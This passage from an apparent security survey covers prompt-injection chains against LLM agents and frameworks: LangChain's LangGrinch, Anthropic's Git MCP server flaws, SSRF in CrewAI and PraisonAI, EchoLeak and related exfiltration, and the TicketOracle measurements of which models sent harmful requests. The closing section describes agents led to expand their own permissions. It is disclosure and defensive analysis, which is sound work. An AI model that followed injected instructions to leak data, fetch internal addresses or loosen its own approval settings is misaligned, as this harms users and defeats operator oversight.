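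The model supplied only a city name to the search tool, but the name became part of a Python program, much as O'Brien's name became part of a database query. A search for hotels in L'Aquila would presumably have broken the filter, because the apostrophe would end the quotation early and Python would try to read the rest of the name as code. An attacker could supply a value with working code after the apostrophe.

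Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger and added a check. It accepted only a one-line function and rejected any function that contained a name on a blocklist, but permitted all other names. It then ran the function without access to Python's built-in functions, such as the one that opens files.

The blocklist was weak because Python offers many routes to the same capability, and the list covered only some of them. Microsoft's researchers found that a function of the permitted form could use unlisted names to regain abilities the check was supposed to remove. Developers would have to predict every such route for a blocklist to work, including any that a later version of Python or an added library might open.

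The repaired version relies mainly on allowlists, which permit only what they name. It has four layers:

- An allowlist of code elements admits safe ones such as comparisons, true-or-false logic, arithmetic and fixed values.
- An allowlist of functions limits what the filter can call.
- A blocklist bars the attributes that lead from an ordinary object into Python's internal classes.
- A restriction on names lets the filter refer to the record it is examining and to no other variable.

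A filter that compares a hotel's city with "Paris" passes all four layers. The new check still includes a blocklist, but the filter's safety no longer depends on the list being complete. Users get the fix by upgrading the Python package to version 1.39.4.

MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), rates the flaw critical and suggests avoiding the In-Memory Vector Store in production as a workaround. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment a day after the record appeared in February 2026 and listed no known exploitation. Microsoft demonstrated the attack on an agent that its own researchers had built, which shows that the attack works but not how many deployed agents met both conditions.

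Upgrading also doesn't show whether someone exploited the flaw beforehand. Microsoft advises operators to identify when they ran a vulnerable version and to search that period for signs of exploitation on the machine itself, such as unexpected programs that the agent started. The company disclosed the flaw together with another in the framework's file transfer functions (CVE-2026-25592), and concluded from both that developers should treat any tool argument the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

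### Replies that change how a program reads them

A program can run a model's output as code while still parsing it. vLLM has parsers that find the tool calls in a reply and convert their arguments into Python values. One parser used `eval` to convert arguments whose type it did not recognise (CVE-2025-9141). Code in such an argument would run on the server before any tool received it, so secure tool code would not have prevented the attack. vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.10.1.1.

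LangChain had a similar but subtler flaw: the framework could treat text from a model as one of its own objects (CVE-2025-68664). Cyata (2025), a company that sells software for managing AI agents, discovered the flaw shortly before Christmas and named it LangGrinch.

The flaw involved serialization, which LangChain uses to cache, log or send messages, tool calls and other working objects.

LangChain writes much of this data as dictionaries, which store each value under a label called a key. It reserves the key `lc` to mark a dictionary that represents one of its own objects. When the loading code finds that key, it reads the rest of the dictionary as a description of the object to create.

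Ordinary data can contain the same key, either by coincidence or because someone put it there. The saving code should escape a dictionary like this by wrapping it so that the loading code leaves it as plain data. LangChain's saving functions instead wrote the dictionary out unchanged, and the loading code later treated it as a genuine LangChain object.

Cyata's researcher started with the loading code, a common place to look for dangerous behaviour, and later traced the problem to a step missing from the saving code. The omission had gone unnoticed for about two and a half years. Cyata suggests that reviewers notice a wrong line of code more easily than a missing one.

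### How a model's reply could carry the key

Besides the text the user sees, a reply in LangChain has fields for extra arguments and for information about the response, and these can contain dictionaries. According to LangChain's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), an attacker can control these fields through prompt injection. Some of LangChain's functions for streaming, or delivering output piece by piece, then routinely save and reload the fields.

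The advisory calls this the most common route and lists 12 affected uses in all, including message histories, caches, and documents loaded from a vector store. The trust boundary that failed was inside the application. The loading code trusted the data because LangChain itself had written it.

This separates LangGrinch from many other deserialization flaws in AI software. Ma and colleagues give the example of a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library (CVE-2024-11394), in which a malicious model file could run code as soon as someone loaded it, without the model producing any output. A user could avoid that attack by refusing files from unknown sources, but this would not have protected a LangChain application that reloaded its own data.

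### What LangGrinch could expose

The main danger was to secrets in environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and access keys. LangChain's loading code could look up a secret there and insert it into the object it was rebuilding, and before the fix it did so by default. If the rebuilt data then appeared somewhere the attacker could read, such as a conversation's history, the attacker could read the secret too.

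Cyata also found a way for an attacker to steal secrets without seeing any of the model's replies. One of the classes that LangChain permitted sent a web request as soon as an object of that class was created. The planted data could set both the request's destination and the secret sent with it.

LangChain limited the damage by creating only classes from an allowlist of packages. Cyata had hoped to show remote code execution but found only an indirect possibility, in which the planted data creates an object containing a Jinja2 template and the application later renders the template. Cyata could not confirm any case in which loading the data was enough by itself to run code.

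The severity score of 9.3 reflects this pattern, with the effect rated high on confidentiality, low on integrity, and none on availability. Neither the advisory nor Cyata's report measures how often an injection would lead a model to produce the necessary fields, and the score does not account for this.

Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain published its advisory on 23 December, with fixes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package. The saving functions now escape any ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved key. By default, the loading code now creates only objects from the core package, no longer reads secrets from environment variables, and blocks Jinja2 templates. These changes would limit the damage if attackers found another way to plant data. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

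### How far the repairs go

In all of these cases, a program treated text as code or as program objects without an adequate check. The repairs differ in how far they prevent this. LangChain's escaping prevents it completely, because a dictionary from a model's reply now stays a dictionary whatever keys it contains. The numerical library in LLMMathChain and the allowlists in Semantic Kernel still evaluate what the model writes, but restrict it to a small language meant to have no dangerous commands. Langroid's sanitising seems less certain to work because it targets common attacks, so it may share the weakness of Semantic Kernel's old blocklist.

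A chatbot that answers new questions about a database needs to run SQL that no programmer wrote in advance, so its developers can't easily stop using generated queries. They can still restrict the kinds of statement it runs and the rows its account can access.

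## Tool arguments that reach the shell and the file system

In most tools, the developer fixes the operation in advance, such as showing the changes in a code repository, and the model fills in one or two values instead of writing a whole query. These tools should be easier to secure than those that run generated SQL, but a file name or version label can do as much damage as a program if the tool passes it on without the right check.

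### What a schema can't check

Most arguments, like the weather lookup's `location`, only have to be strings, and the tool's code determines their effect. For example, a tool that searches a user's notes might have one argument, the text to look for.

A tool is open to command injection if it pastes the text of an argument into a line for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In 2025, this flaw affected a server that an independent developer wrote for agents to work with Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package*, a page in the code-hosting company's database of flaws, the server built shell commands from unchecked tool arguments, so an attacker could run commands with the server's privileges.

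The developer of the notes tool can avoid the shell by starting the search program directly and giving it a list of separate arguments. Punctuation in the text then can't start a second command, but most command-line programs still treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Someone who keeps a weather diary might search it for "-5", and the common search program `grep` would treat this as an option to show five lines of context around each match. An attacker who deliberately supplies an option this way to change the program's behaviour is using argument injection.

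A schema also treats a file path as a string. A developer can write a stricter schema that bans leading hyphens or certain characters, but no schema can confirm that a path stays inside the permitted folder, because the folder may contain a symbolic link that redirects to another location. A program has to query the file system to find out where the link leads.

Path checks can themselves be flawed. The Filesystem MCP server, another of the protocol's official examples, lets an agent read and write files in folders the user has chosen. Its check could accept a path outside those folders if the path began with the same characters as a permitted one, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025). If the user had permitted `notes`, for example, the check might also accept a neighbouring folder called `notes-private`. The server also followed symbolic links out of permitted folders, as GitLab's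 *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's Git server, `mcp-server-git`, is a reference implementation meant to show other developers how to give agents access to code repositories. In January 2026 Cyata, the company that found LangGrinch, disclosed three flaws in it. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that an attacker could exploit all three by planting text in something the assistant reads, such as a project's README or a web page.

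Cyata's researcher found the first problem by reading the server's code. A user could start the server with a setting that appeared to confine it to one repository. But every tool call also included a repository path, which the server used without checking it against the setting (CVE-2025-68145). An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore work on any repository the server's process could reach.

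The `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, accepted any folder on the machine (CVE-2025-68143). The official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), explains that the server's other tools worked only on existing repositories, so they couldn't reach an ordinary folder until `git_init` turned it into a repository. An attacker could then have the agent read files from a folder of login keys into the model's context. Cyata notes that the flaw didn't send the files anywhere, so the attacker would still have needed a way to get them out.

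The third flaw was argument injection (CVE-2025-68144). The `git_diff` tool compares versions of a project, and the model supplies the name of a version. The server passed this name to Git without checking it, and Git treated it as an option if it looked like one. One Git option saves the comparison to a file, so an attacker could choose a file for the server to overwrite. The comparison was usually empty, so the file lost its contents. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists the same missing check in `git_checkout`, which switches between versions.

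### How a second server led to code execution

None of these flaws alone let an attacker run code, but it became possible when the agent also had the Filesystem server. Git can run commands listed in a repository's settings, for example to convert files as it stores or retrieves them. The Git server had no tool for writing those settings, but the Filesystem server could write them because they are in an ordinary text file. An attacker who could steer the agent's use of both servers could therefore make Git run a command of their choice.

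Cyata says the flaws worked in any configuration, which is true for reading and destroying files. Code execution also required a way to write files, such as the Filesystem server or a coding editor's built-in file writing. Cyata says most setups had at least one of the two, although some of these routes have since become more restricted.

### From the first report to the fixes

Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a service that passes security reports to companies. The report covered the unchecked repository path and the use of `git_init` to read files. The next day its status changed to "informative", which on HackerOne means a report doesn't call for immediate action. Cyata kept looking and sent a second report on 6 July, covering the argument injection and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

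Version 2025.9.25 removed `git_init` because the server was only meant to work on existing repositories. The other two fixes came on 17 December, almost six months after the first report, and reached users in version 2025.12.18. Arghire's *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure* dates all three fixes to December, but MITRE's record and the security news site The Hacker News list the `git_init` fix under version 2025.9.25.

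Both December fixes are checks in ordinary code. The server now resolves the configured and requested paths, including any symbolic links, and confirms that the requested path is inside the configured one, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). To prevent argument injection, it rejects values that begin with a hyphen and uses Git to check that the value refers to something in the repository's history.

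The Hacker News lists these severity scores:

| Flaw | Type | Fixed in | CVSS version 3 | CVSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Path traversal | 2025.9.25 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Argument injection | 2025.12.18 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Path traversal | 2025.12.18 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The flaws are rated "high" under the older scoring system and "medium" under the newer one, version 4. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that Cyata attributes the gap to version 4's finer detail. For example, version 4 rates harm to the vulnerable program separately from harm to other systems. MITRE records no harm to the Git server itself from the `git_init` flaw but high harm to other systems, which probably explains much of the lower score. A user who sorts updates by the newer score could easily postpone the fix for this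 flaw, even though the "other systems" may include the user's own files.

No attacks exploiting the flaws in Anthropic's Git MCP server are known. CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the official record for `git_init`, but it did so on 18 December, a month before Cyata published the details. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* later reported no evidence of attacks either. Neither source describes a search for past attacks, so a few could have gone unnoticed.

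The server's boundary has failed twice more since then. Its `git_add` tool, which selects files for Git to record, accepted paths outside the repository, and a later upload could have sent those files to an outsider. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) traces this to a Python library function that did not enforce the boundary. The flaw existed even though the tool did not pass these paths to the command line. Version 2026.1.14 fixed it.

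The other failure involved a small file that tells Git a repository's data is stored elsewhere. If a folder inside the permitted repository contained such a file, tool calls could read and change a repository outside it. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that the developers fixed this in version 2026.10.28. It adds that the project's setup instructions don't name a version, so users need to check which one they are running.

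### Semantic Kernel's file-transfer function

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework, had a path flaw with a different origin (CVE-2026-25592). One of its plugins lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own file system. Code in the sandbox can't access the host, the machine where the agent runs. Users still need to move files between the two, perhaps to save a chart the code has drawn, so the plugin has upload and download functions that run on the host.

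In the .NET version of the framework, a label accidentally made the download function available to the model as a tool. Microsoft explains that the model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and that no code checked the location. Injected text could therefore lead an agent to move a harmful file out of the sandbox to a location where the host would later run it.

In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted the path of any file on the host, so an attacker could have copied passwords or keys into the sandbox.

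An unchecked path is a smaller risk when only a developer's own code supplies it. The label let the model supply it too, without any change to the code that saved the file. Hardy's compiler failed similarly when someone gave it a new permission without changing its old code. Reviewers who read only the body of the download function could have missed the problem, because the mistake was in who could call it.

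Microsoft's main fix was to remove the label, so the model can no longer call the function. The company says this change alone breaks the attack. It also added a check for developers who call the function from their own programs. The check works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Uploads have similar protection, but developers have to turn it on. Users of the .NET version need 1.71.0 or later.

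Anthropic made the same kind of repair when it removed `git_init`. Removing a tool is a stronger defense than checking its arguments because the model can no longer supply any, but it only works for tools the agent can do without. Developers could catch accidental exposure like Microsoft's by comparing the tools the model receives with the tools they meant to offer.

### Why argument injection is a design fault

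The flaw in `git_diff` stems from a common design. Developers often let agents search files and inspect code with existing programs, because these are fast and well tested. For safety, they may list the programs an agent can run without asking the user. The list contains only program names, so it allows everything each program can do. Git, for example, can save its output to a file the user chooses, a convenient feature that becomes dangerous when a stranger's text can influence the command's options.

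In October 2025 the security company Trail of Bits reported that its testers had used argument injection in pre-approved commands to run code without the user's approval in three popular agents, which it did not name. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* attributes the problem more to the architecture than to any single missing check. Blocking every command-line option would make the approved programs useless, but to block only the dangerous ones a developer has to know what all of them do, and common utilities have hundreds between them. The list of blocked options is a blocklist inside an allowlist, and it has the same weakness as Semantic Kernel's old search filter.

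Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defence, so that a misused program can reach very little. Where that isn't possible, it recommends a facade, a set of handlers that each perform one operation. For a search, for example, the model supplies only the search text, and the handler checks it and builds the command. The handler should start the program without a shell and put a separator, usually two hyphens, before the model's text to mark the end of the options. `grep` would then search the weather diary for "-5", as its owner intended.

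The separator doesn't work for every argument. In many Git commands it marks where file paths begin, so Git would treat a version name placed after it as the name of a file. This may be why the developers of `mcp-server-git` check the value instead.

A facade also protects only the arguments that its developers check. Anthropic's Git server already had a separate tool for each operation, but `git_diff` was still vulnerable. Nine months after Anthropic's fix, OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, described the same omission in three tools of `git-mcp-server`. The tools accepted values with a leading hyphen, which let an attacker write files outside the repository. This may well be the same independent project that had the command injection flaw in 2025, since the names match. If so, its developers had to deal with the shell and with Git's options separately.

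Trail of Bits considers a list of "safe" commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". It advises developers who keep one anyway to make it as short as possible and regularly compare it with public catalogues of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse. It also recommends logging every command and involving the user again when a series of tool calls looks suspicious. Logs won't stop an attack, but they would help show whether anyone exploited the flaws in the Git server before they were fixed, which remains unknown.

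### Tools that are unsafe together

Cyata told The Register, as quoted by TechRadar, that each MCP server "might look safe in isolation" but that Git and Filesystem made "a toxic combination". The Filesystem server worked as designed when it wrote a text file in a permitted folder, and so did Git when it ran a command from its settings. The danger was that Git would carry out instructions in a file that the Filesystem server could write.

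The Git server had three flaws of its own, and Cyata found the first by reading a few lines of one program. A careful review of that server alone could have found all three.

It might still have underestimated them. Cyata's first report described the missing path checks but not code execution, and it received the status "informative". Anthropic reopened the case after a second report showed what the Git server could do alongside a tool that writes files. That report also included the argument injection, and Cyata doesn't give Anthropic's reasons, so the combination may not have been why the case was reopened. But the combination changed the worst known outcome from lost or exposed files to an outsider running code.

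Semantic Kernel's plugin had a similar problem within a single product. The tool that ran Python could create a harmful file, but only inside the sandbox. The download function could move files but not write their contents. A reviewer who assessed only the Python tool would reasonably have relied on the sandbox to contain the file.

Reviewing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, even ignoring the order of calls. A more manageable method is to list what each tool can write and what it reads as settings or code, then look for overlaps. For the two MCP servers, the list would show that Filesystem could write to project folders and that Git took commands from a file in those folders. A user could then keep Git's settings out of the file tool's reach. This precaution still makes sense with the patched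 versions, because Git still runs commands from its settings.

Whoever assembles the agent has to do this review, because the developers of a single server don't know what else a user will install or whether the user's editor can write files. Cyata advises users to audit which servers run together and to watch for Git repositories that appear in unexpected folders. SiliconANGLE also advises restricting which servers and tools an agent may use, and judging its permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool. The review needs repeating whenever someone adds a server or an update gives an existing one a new tool.

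## Server-side requests and unsafe display of model output

Attacks through the Git and file tools did damage on the machine where the tools ran. In chains that cross a network, an agent's server may fetch an address that an attacker chose, or a user's browser may run a script or contact an outside site when it displays the model's output.

### What an agent's server can reach

A company's internal services often accept requests from the same network without a password because outsiders can't connect to them, but an agent that runs inside the network can. Suppose a company runs a research assistant on the same network as its staff directory and gives the assistant a tool for fetching web pages. If planted text leads the model to request the directory's address, the tool will fetch the directory as it would any other page, and the model may repeat the contents in its answer.

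The large cloud providers run a metadata service at an internal address. A rented machine can query it for its own settings and often for temporary credentials to the customer's other cloud services. Older versions of Amazon's service answer any simple request from the machine, so an attacker who can make the machine fetch that address may get into the customer's cloud account without breaking into the machine.

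PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had a web-crawling tool that fetched any address it received (CVE-2026-40150). According to Corgea's *PraisonAIAgents has SSRF and Local File Read via Unvalidated URLs*, prompt injection in a crawled page could direct an agent to the metadata service, internal services or files on the server. Corgea also notes that another tool in the package already refused internal addresses, but the developers had not applied that check to the crawler.

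### CrewAI's search tools

CrewAI, another framework for teams of agents, had a similar flaw in the tools that search documents and web pages for relevant passages (CVE-2026-2286). The tools did not properly validate the addresses they received, so an attacker could obtain content from internal and cloud services. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described the flaw in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). Yarden Porat of Cyata reported it and three others, one in a tool that loads files and two in the way CrewAI isolated model-written code.

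CERT/CC presents the four flaws as a chain. An attacker who can influence an agent through direct or indirect prompt injection could use them to read files, run code, send requests from the server and steal credentials. The advisory assumes that the agent has CrewAI's code-running tool, but the SSRF flaw is in the search tools and probably didn't depend on the code tool.

That distinction mattered to users for several weeks because there was no complete patch when CERT/CC published its advisory on 30 March 2026, although it had notified CrewAI on 5 January. Most of its interim advice was to disable or isolate the code tool. Only the advice to limit the agent's exposure to untrusted input would have done much against SSRF.

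On 20 May CrewAI said its current releases fix all four flaws. More than 20 tools now use a central check that refuses private, internal and metadata addresses. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package* (2026) lists the SSRF flaw in versions before 1.14.0. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 1 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-2286* (2026).

The new check was flawed because it looked up the address once, approved it and passed the original address to the fetching code, which could then reach a different destination (CVE-2026-62240). The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-62240 Detail* (2026), lists a disclosure date in July and a fix in version 1.15.1. Rapid7 reports that PraisonAI's developers made the same mistake when they added a check to their crawler, and fixed it in version 1.6.58.

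A web address can redirect to another site or start pointing to a different machine, much as a symbolic link redirects a file path, so the tool has to check the actual destination every time it connects.

### The TicketOracle experiment

The CrewAI and PraisonAI advisories don't measure how often a model would send the harmful request. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian measured this with TicketOracle, a concert assistant they built as a testbed.

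TicketOracle has a public side, where visitors can chat with the assistant and leave reviews, and an administrative interface that holds users' addresses and phone numbers. Only programs on the same machine, including the assistant, can reach the interface. The assistant's tool can only fetch URLs, but fetching the right URL on the interface deletes an account or a concert. The attacker is an outsider who knows that the assistant can fetch URLs and who can guess common names for administrative pages.

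The researchers tried five attacks:

- **Port probing.** The agent contacts a numbered port on its own machine, and its answer shows the attacker whether a program is listening there.
- **Data leak.** The agent fetches the user records and repeats them in the chat.
- **Visible change.** The agent fetches an address that deletes something, and reports the confirmation.
- **Blind change.** The agent makes a similar request, but the interface returns an empty reply. The researchers used a log to confirm that the request had arrived.
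- **Planted review.** The instruction is in a concert review, and the agent reads it when another customer asks about the concert.

In the first four attacks, the attacker types the request into the chat. The researchers ran each attack ten times against each model. They also repeated the attacks with a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and instructed the model to refuse all others.

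| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Visible change | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
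| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary prompt, the typed attacks succeeded in 143 of 280 trials, or about half. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

The models' refusals also don't correspond to how much harm a request would do. GPT-oss never leaked the user records when an attacker asked for them, but always made the visible change. Gemini always made the visible change and never made the blind one, although both alter the application's data in the same way. An operator who tested GPT-oss only for data leaks would have judged it safe and could then have lost accounts.

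The table may understate how many harmful requests the models sent. Except in the blind attack, a trial counted as a success only if the agent both made the request and repeated the result in its answer. An agent that deleted an account without mentioning it would have counted as a failure.

The zero success rates also call for some caution. If 40 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%, and these attempts were not independent. Claude's refusals, for example, became shorter as the same request was repeated. The researchers also didn't refine their wording against the models that refused, which a determined attacker would do.

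The stricter prompt stopped every typed attack on every model but was less reliable against the planted review. Successful attacks through the review fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that a prompt can't serve as the main security boundary. The Llama results support this, but they don't show that the stricter prompt made Llama more vulnerable, because the researchers had also added text to the review aimed at the new rule.

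The list of permitted addresses existed only in the prompt, so enforcement depended on the model. The tool could have enforced the list in code, and a limit on the server's outbound traffic could have blocked the request regardless of the model's output. The administrative interface could also have required a password.

### Replies that run as scripts

The way a program displays the model's reply can create risks on the user's side. Chat interfaces usually turn the reply into part of a web page, with headings, links and pictures. If the interface also passes on the model's HTML unchanged, the browser may run a script contained in the reply.

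In late 2024, the chat site of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could run scripts contained in its model's output. Security researcher Johann Rehberger asked the model for a list of cross-site scripting examples, and one of them ran in the page. According to *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger then put an instruction in a document and uploaded it for analysis. The model followed the instruction and wrote a script, which the browser ran with access to the token that kept the user logged in.

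Anyone with that token could take over the account. Rehberger's demonstration only displayed the token on the screen, but an attacker's script could have sent it elsewhere. He found no dedicated way to report security flaws, so he used the app's contact form. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after it and Rehberger exchanged a few messages.

The standard remedy is to encode the reply before displaying it, so that the browser shows any code as ordinary text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the unsafe handling of model output to CWE-116, the catalogue entry for failing to encode output properly. The flaw can affect people who never use the chat. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that if an application saves the reply in a report or support ticket, any script in the reply could run for whoever opens that document later.

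### Images that carry data away

An interface that removes every script can still leak data through images. A web page usually contains only the addresses of its images, and the browser fetches each image automatically. An address can include extra text, which the server receives as part of the request. If planted text leads the model to add an image whose address ends with the user's next appointment, the browser sends the appointment to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image, even if no image exists.

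*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists this among several ways data can leak. A link works the same way but requires a click. An agent with suitable tools can also send the data directly, or reveal it bit by bit through actions that the attacker can observe.

Encoding scripts doesn't help because loading an image is normal browser behavior. The mistake is letting an address written by the model determine which server the browser contacts. Microsoft prefers to block this with a deterministic rule, one that always applies, because a classifier for injected instructions will sometimes miss one.

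Developers have known about the problem for years. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reported that Microsoft had already fixed it in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed it in Claude, while OpenAI had at that time declined to fix it in ChatGPT. It has since reappeared in features that developers may not have thought of as displaying images.

Cursor, an AI code editor, could draw diagrams from text written in the Mermaid language. In June 2025 Rehberger discovered that a diagram could contain an image from an outside server (CVE-2025-54132). Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes two demonstrations in which Cursor read a source file with an instruction in a comment. In one, the agent searched the project for a secret key and sent it out in an image address. In the other, it sent out the memories Cursor had stored about the developer.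 The finished diagram appeared all at once, so the developer had no chance to see the data leaving.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June, and Cursor's developers resolved it within a week and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. A second record, MITRE's *Cursor* (2025), states that the fix could still be bypassed in versions up to 1.6 and that version 1.7 corrected this in the autumn (CVE-2025-61589). CISA listed no exploitation of either flaw.

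The two records describe almost the same leak but rate it differently. MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) scores the original flaw 4.4 and classifies it as SSRF, although the request went from the developer's editor to an outside server. The second record scores the leak 5.9 and classifies it as exposure of sensitive information. The scores differ only because the first is based on an attacker who already has high privileges and the second on an attacker who has none. The second seems more accurate, since a stranger who writes a comment in a public code file needs no privileges on the victim's machine.

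### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat messages. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported an exploit chain, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that could take data from Copilot after an outsider sent an employee a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Security's own account of the chain.

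The email stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about a related subject and Copilot retrieves it. The model reads the outsider's text alongside internal documents. It follows the email's instruction to put sensitive information from its context in the URL of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loads the image, the request sends the data out. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, though they do have to use Copilot.

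Aim's researchers bypassed four Microsoft safeguards: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, a browser policy that limited where images could come from, and Copilot's normal practice of naming the sources it had used.

The browser policy permitted images only from an approved list of sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted only that service, which then passed the data on. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) classify this step as SSRF. The chain therefore used both routes across a network, because the browser displayed something unsafe and a trusted server made a request for an outsider. An approved list offers little protection if a site on it will contact any other site.

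Ravia places the underlying fault earlier, when text from outside the organisation could direct what the model did with internal data. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a privileged one to reach protected files, which is another description of the confused deputy.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in the spring and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Aim published the chain on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia believes that no setting available to them could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now removes some links and images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

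*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it under command injection, although the attack did not involve an operating system command.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but Willison describes it as an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that the victim didn't have to point the assistant at the malicious text. "Weaponised" is a strong word for a demonstration, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia doesn't report how often the attack worked in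 tests.

### Leaks through the provider's servers

A year later, the same product had a similar chain. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws, one in how Copilot's search page displayed HTML and one SSRF flaw (CVE-2026-42824). This attack needed one click on a link whose address contained text that Copilot treated as a prompt. The Next Web reported that the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that filter suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag it.

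The click could expose emails, files, meeting details and one-time login codes. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) lists image fetches by Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as the last step in the chain, so a Microsoft service again made a request that helped the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, and there was no public evidence of exploitation when Varonis disclosed it.

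Data can also leave without passing through the user's browser. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, began with hidden text in an email to a user who had connected the agent to Gmail. The agent searched the mailbox for sensitive data and visited a web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's server, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August with no known victims.

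A check like CrewAI's would not have stopped ShadowLeak. Such a check blocks requests to internal addresses to protect the services behind them, but ShadowLeak sent the stolen data in a request to the attacker's server, which had an ordinary public address. A fetching tool therefore needs protection against leaks as well as SSRF, and leaks are hard to prevent. Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to resist them, but Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a 2026 case in which Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design.

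## Privilege escalation in coding agents and build systems

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's Deep Research stole data that those assistants could already read. An attacker can do more with a coding agent because it also edits files and runs programs, often on the computer where a developer keeps passwords and access keys.

Coding agents are also the best documented setting for combined chains. In August 2025 Rehberger published the Month of AI Bugs, a series of reports. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists reports for each day from 2 to 5 August, each about a coding agent or a tool such agents use.

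### Why coding agents are exposed

When a developer asks an agent to explain an unfamiliar library, the agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including code comments, documentation and bug reports. The agent usually runs under the developer's account, so it can use the same keys and passwords as the developer's other programs.

A coding agent can write files, and some files in a project folder control other programs. They may set which program the editor starts when it checks code, or list the commands that build the project. Anthropic's Git server became much more dangerous when used with a tool that could write Git's settings, and a coding agent usually has such a tool built in.

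Coding agents may account for so many reports simply because researchers can install most of them on their own computers and attack them without anyone's permission, which they can't do with a company's internal assistant.

### Agents that can change their own permissions

Most coding agents ask for the developer's approval before they run a command, but let the developer turn off this requirement for some or all commands. The agent's software stores that choice in a settings file. If the agent can edit the file without approval, a prompt injection can lead it to expand its own permissions and then take actions that would otherwise have needed approval.

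This attack breaks the trust boundary between the model, which may be following instructions from an untrusted source, and the settings meant to limit it. It doesn't require a bug in the tool that writes files. A guest account that can edit an administrator's nightly script gains privileges in much the same way.

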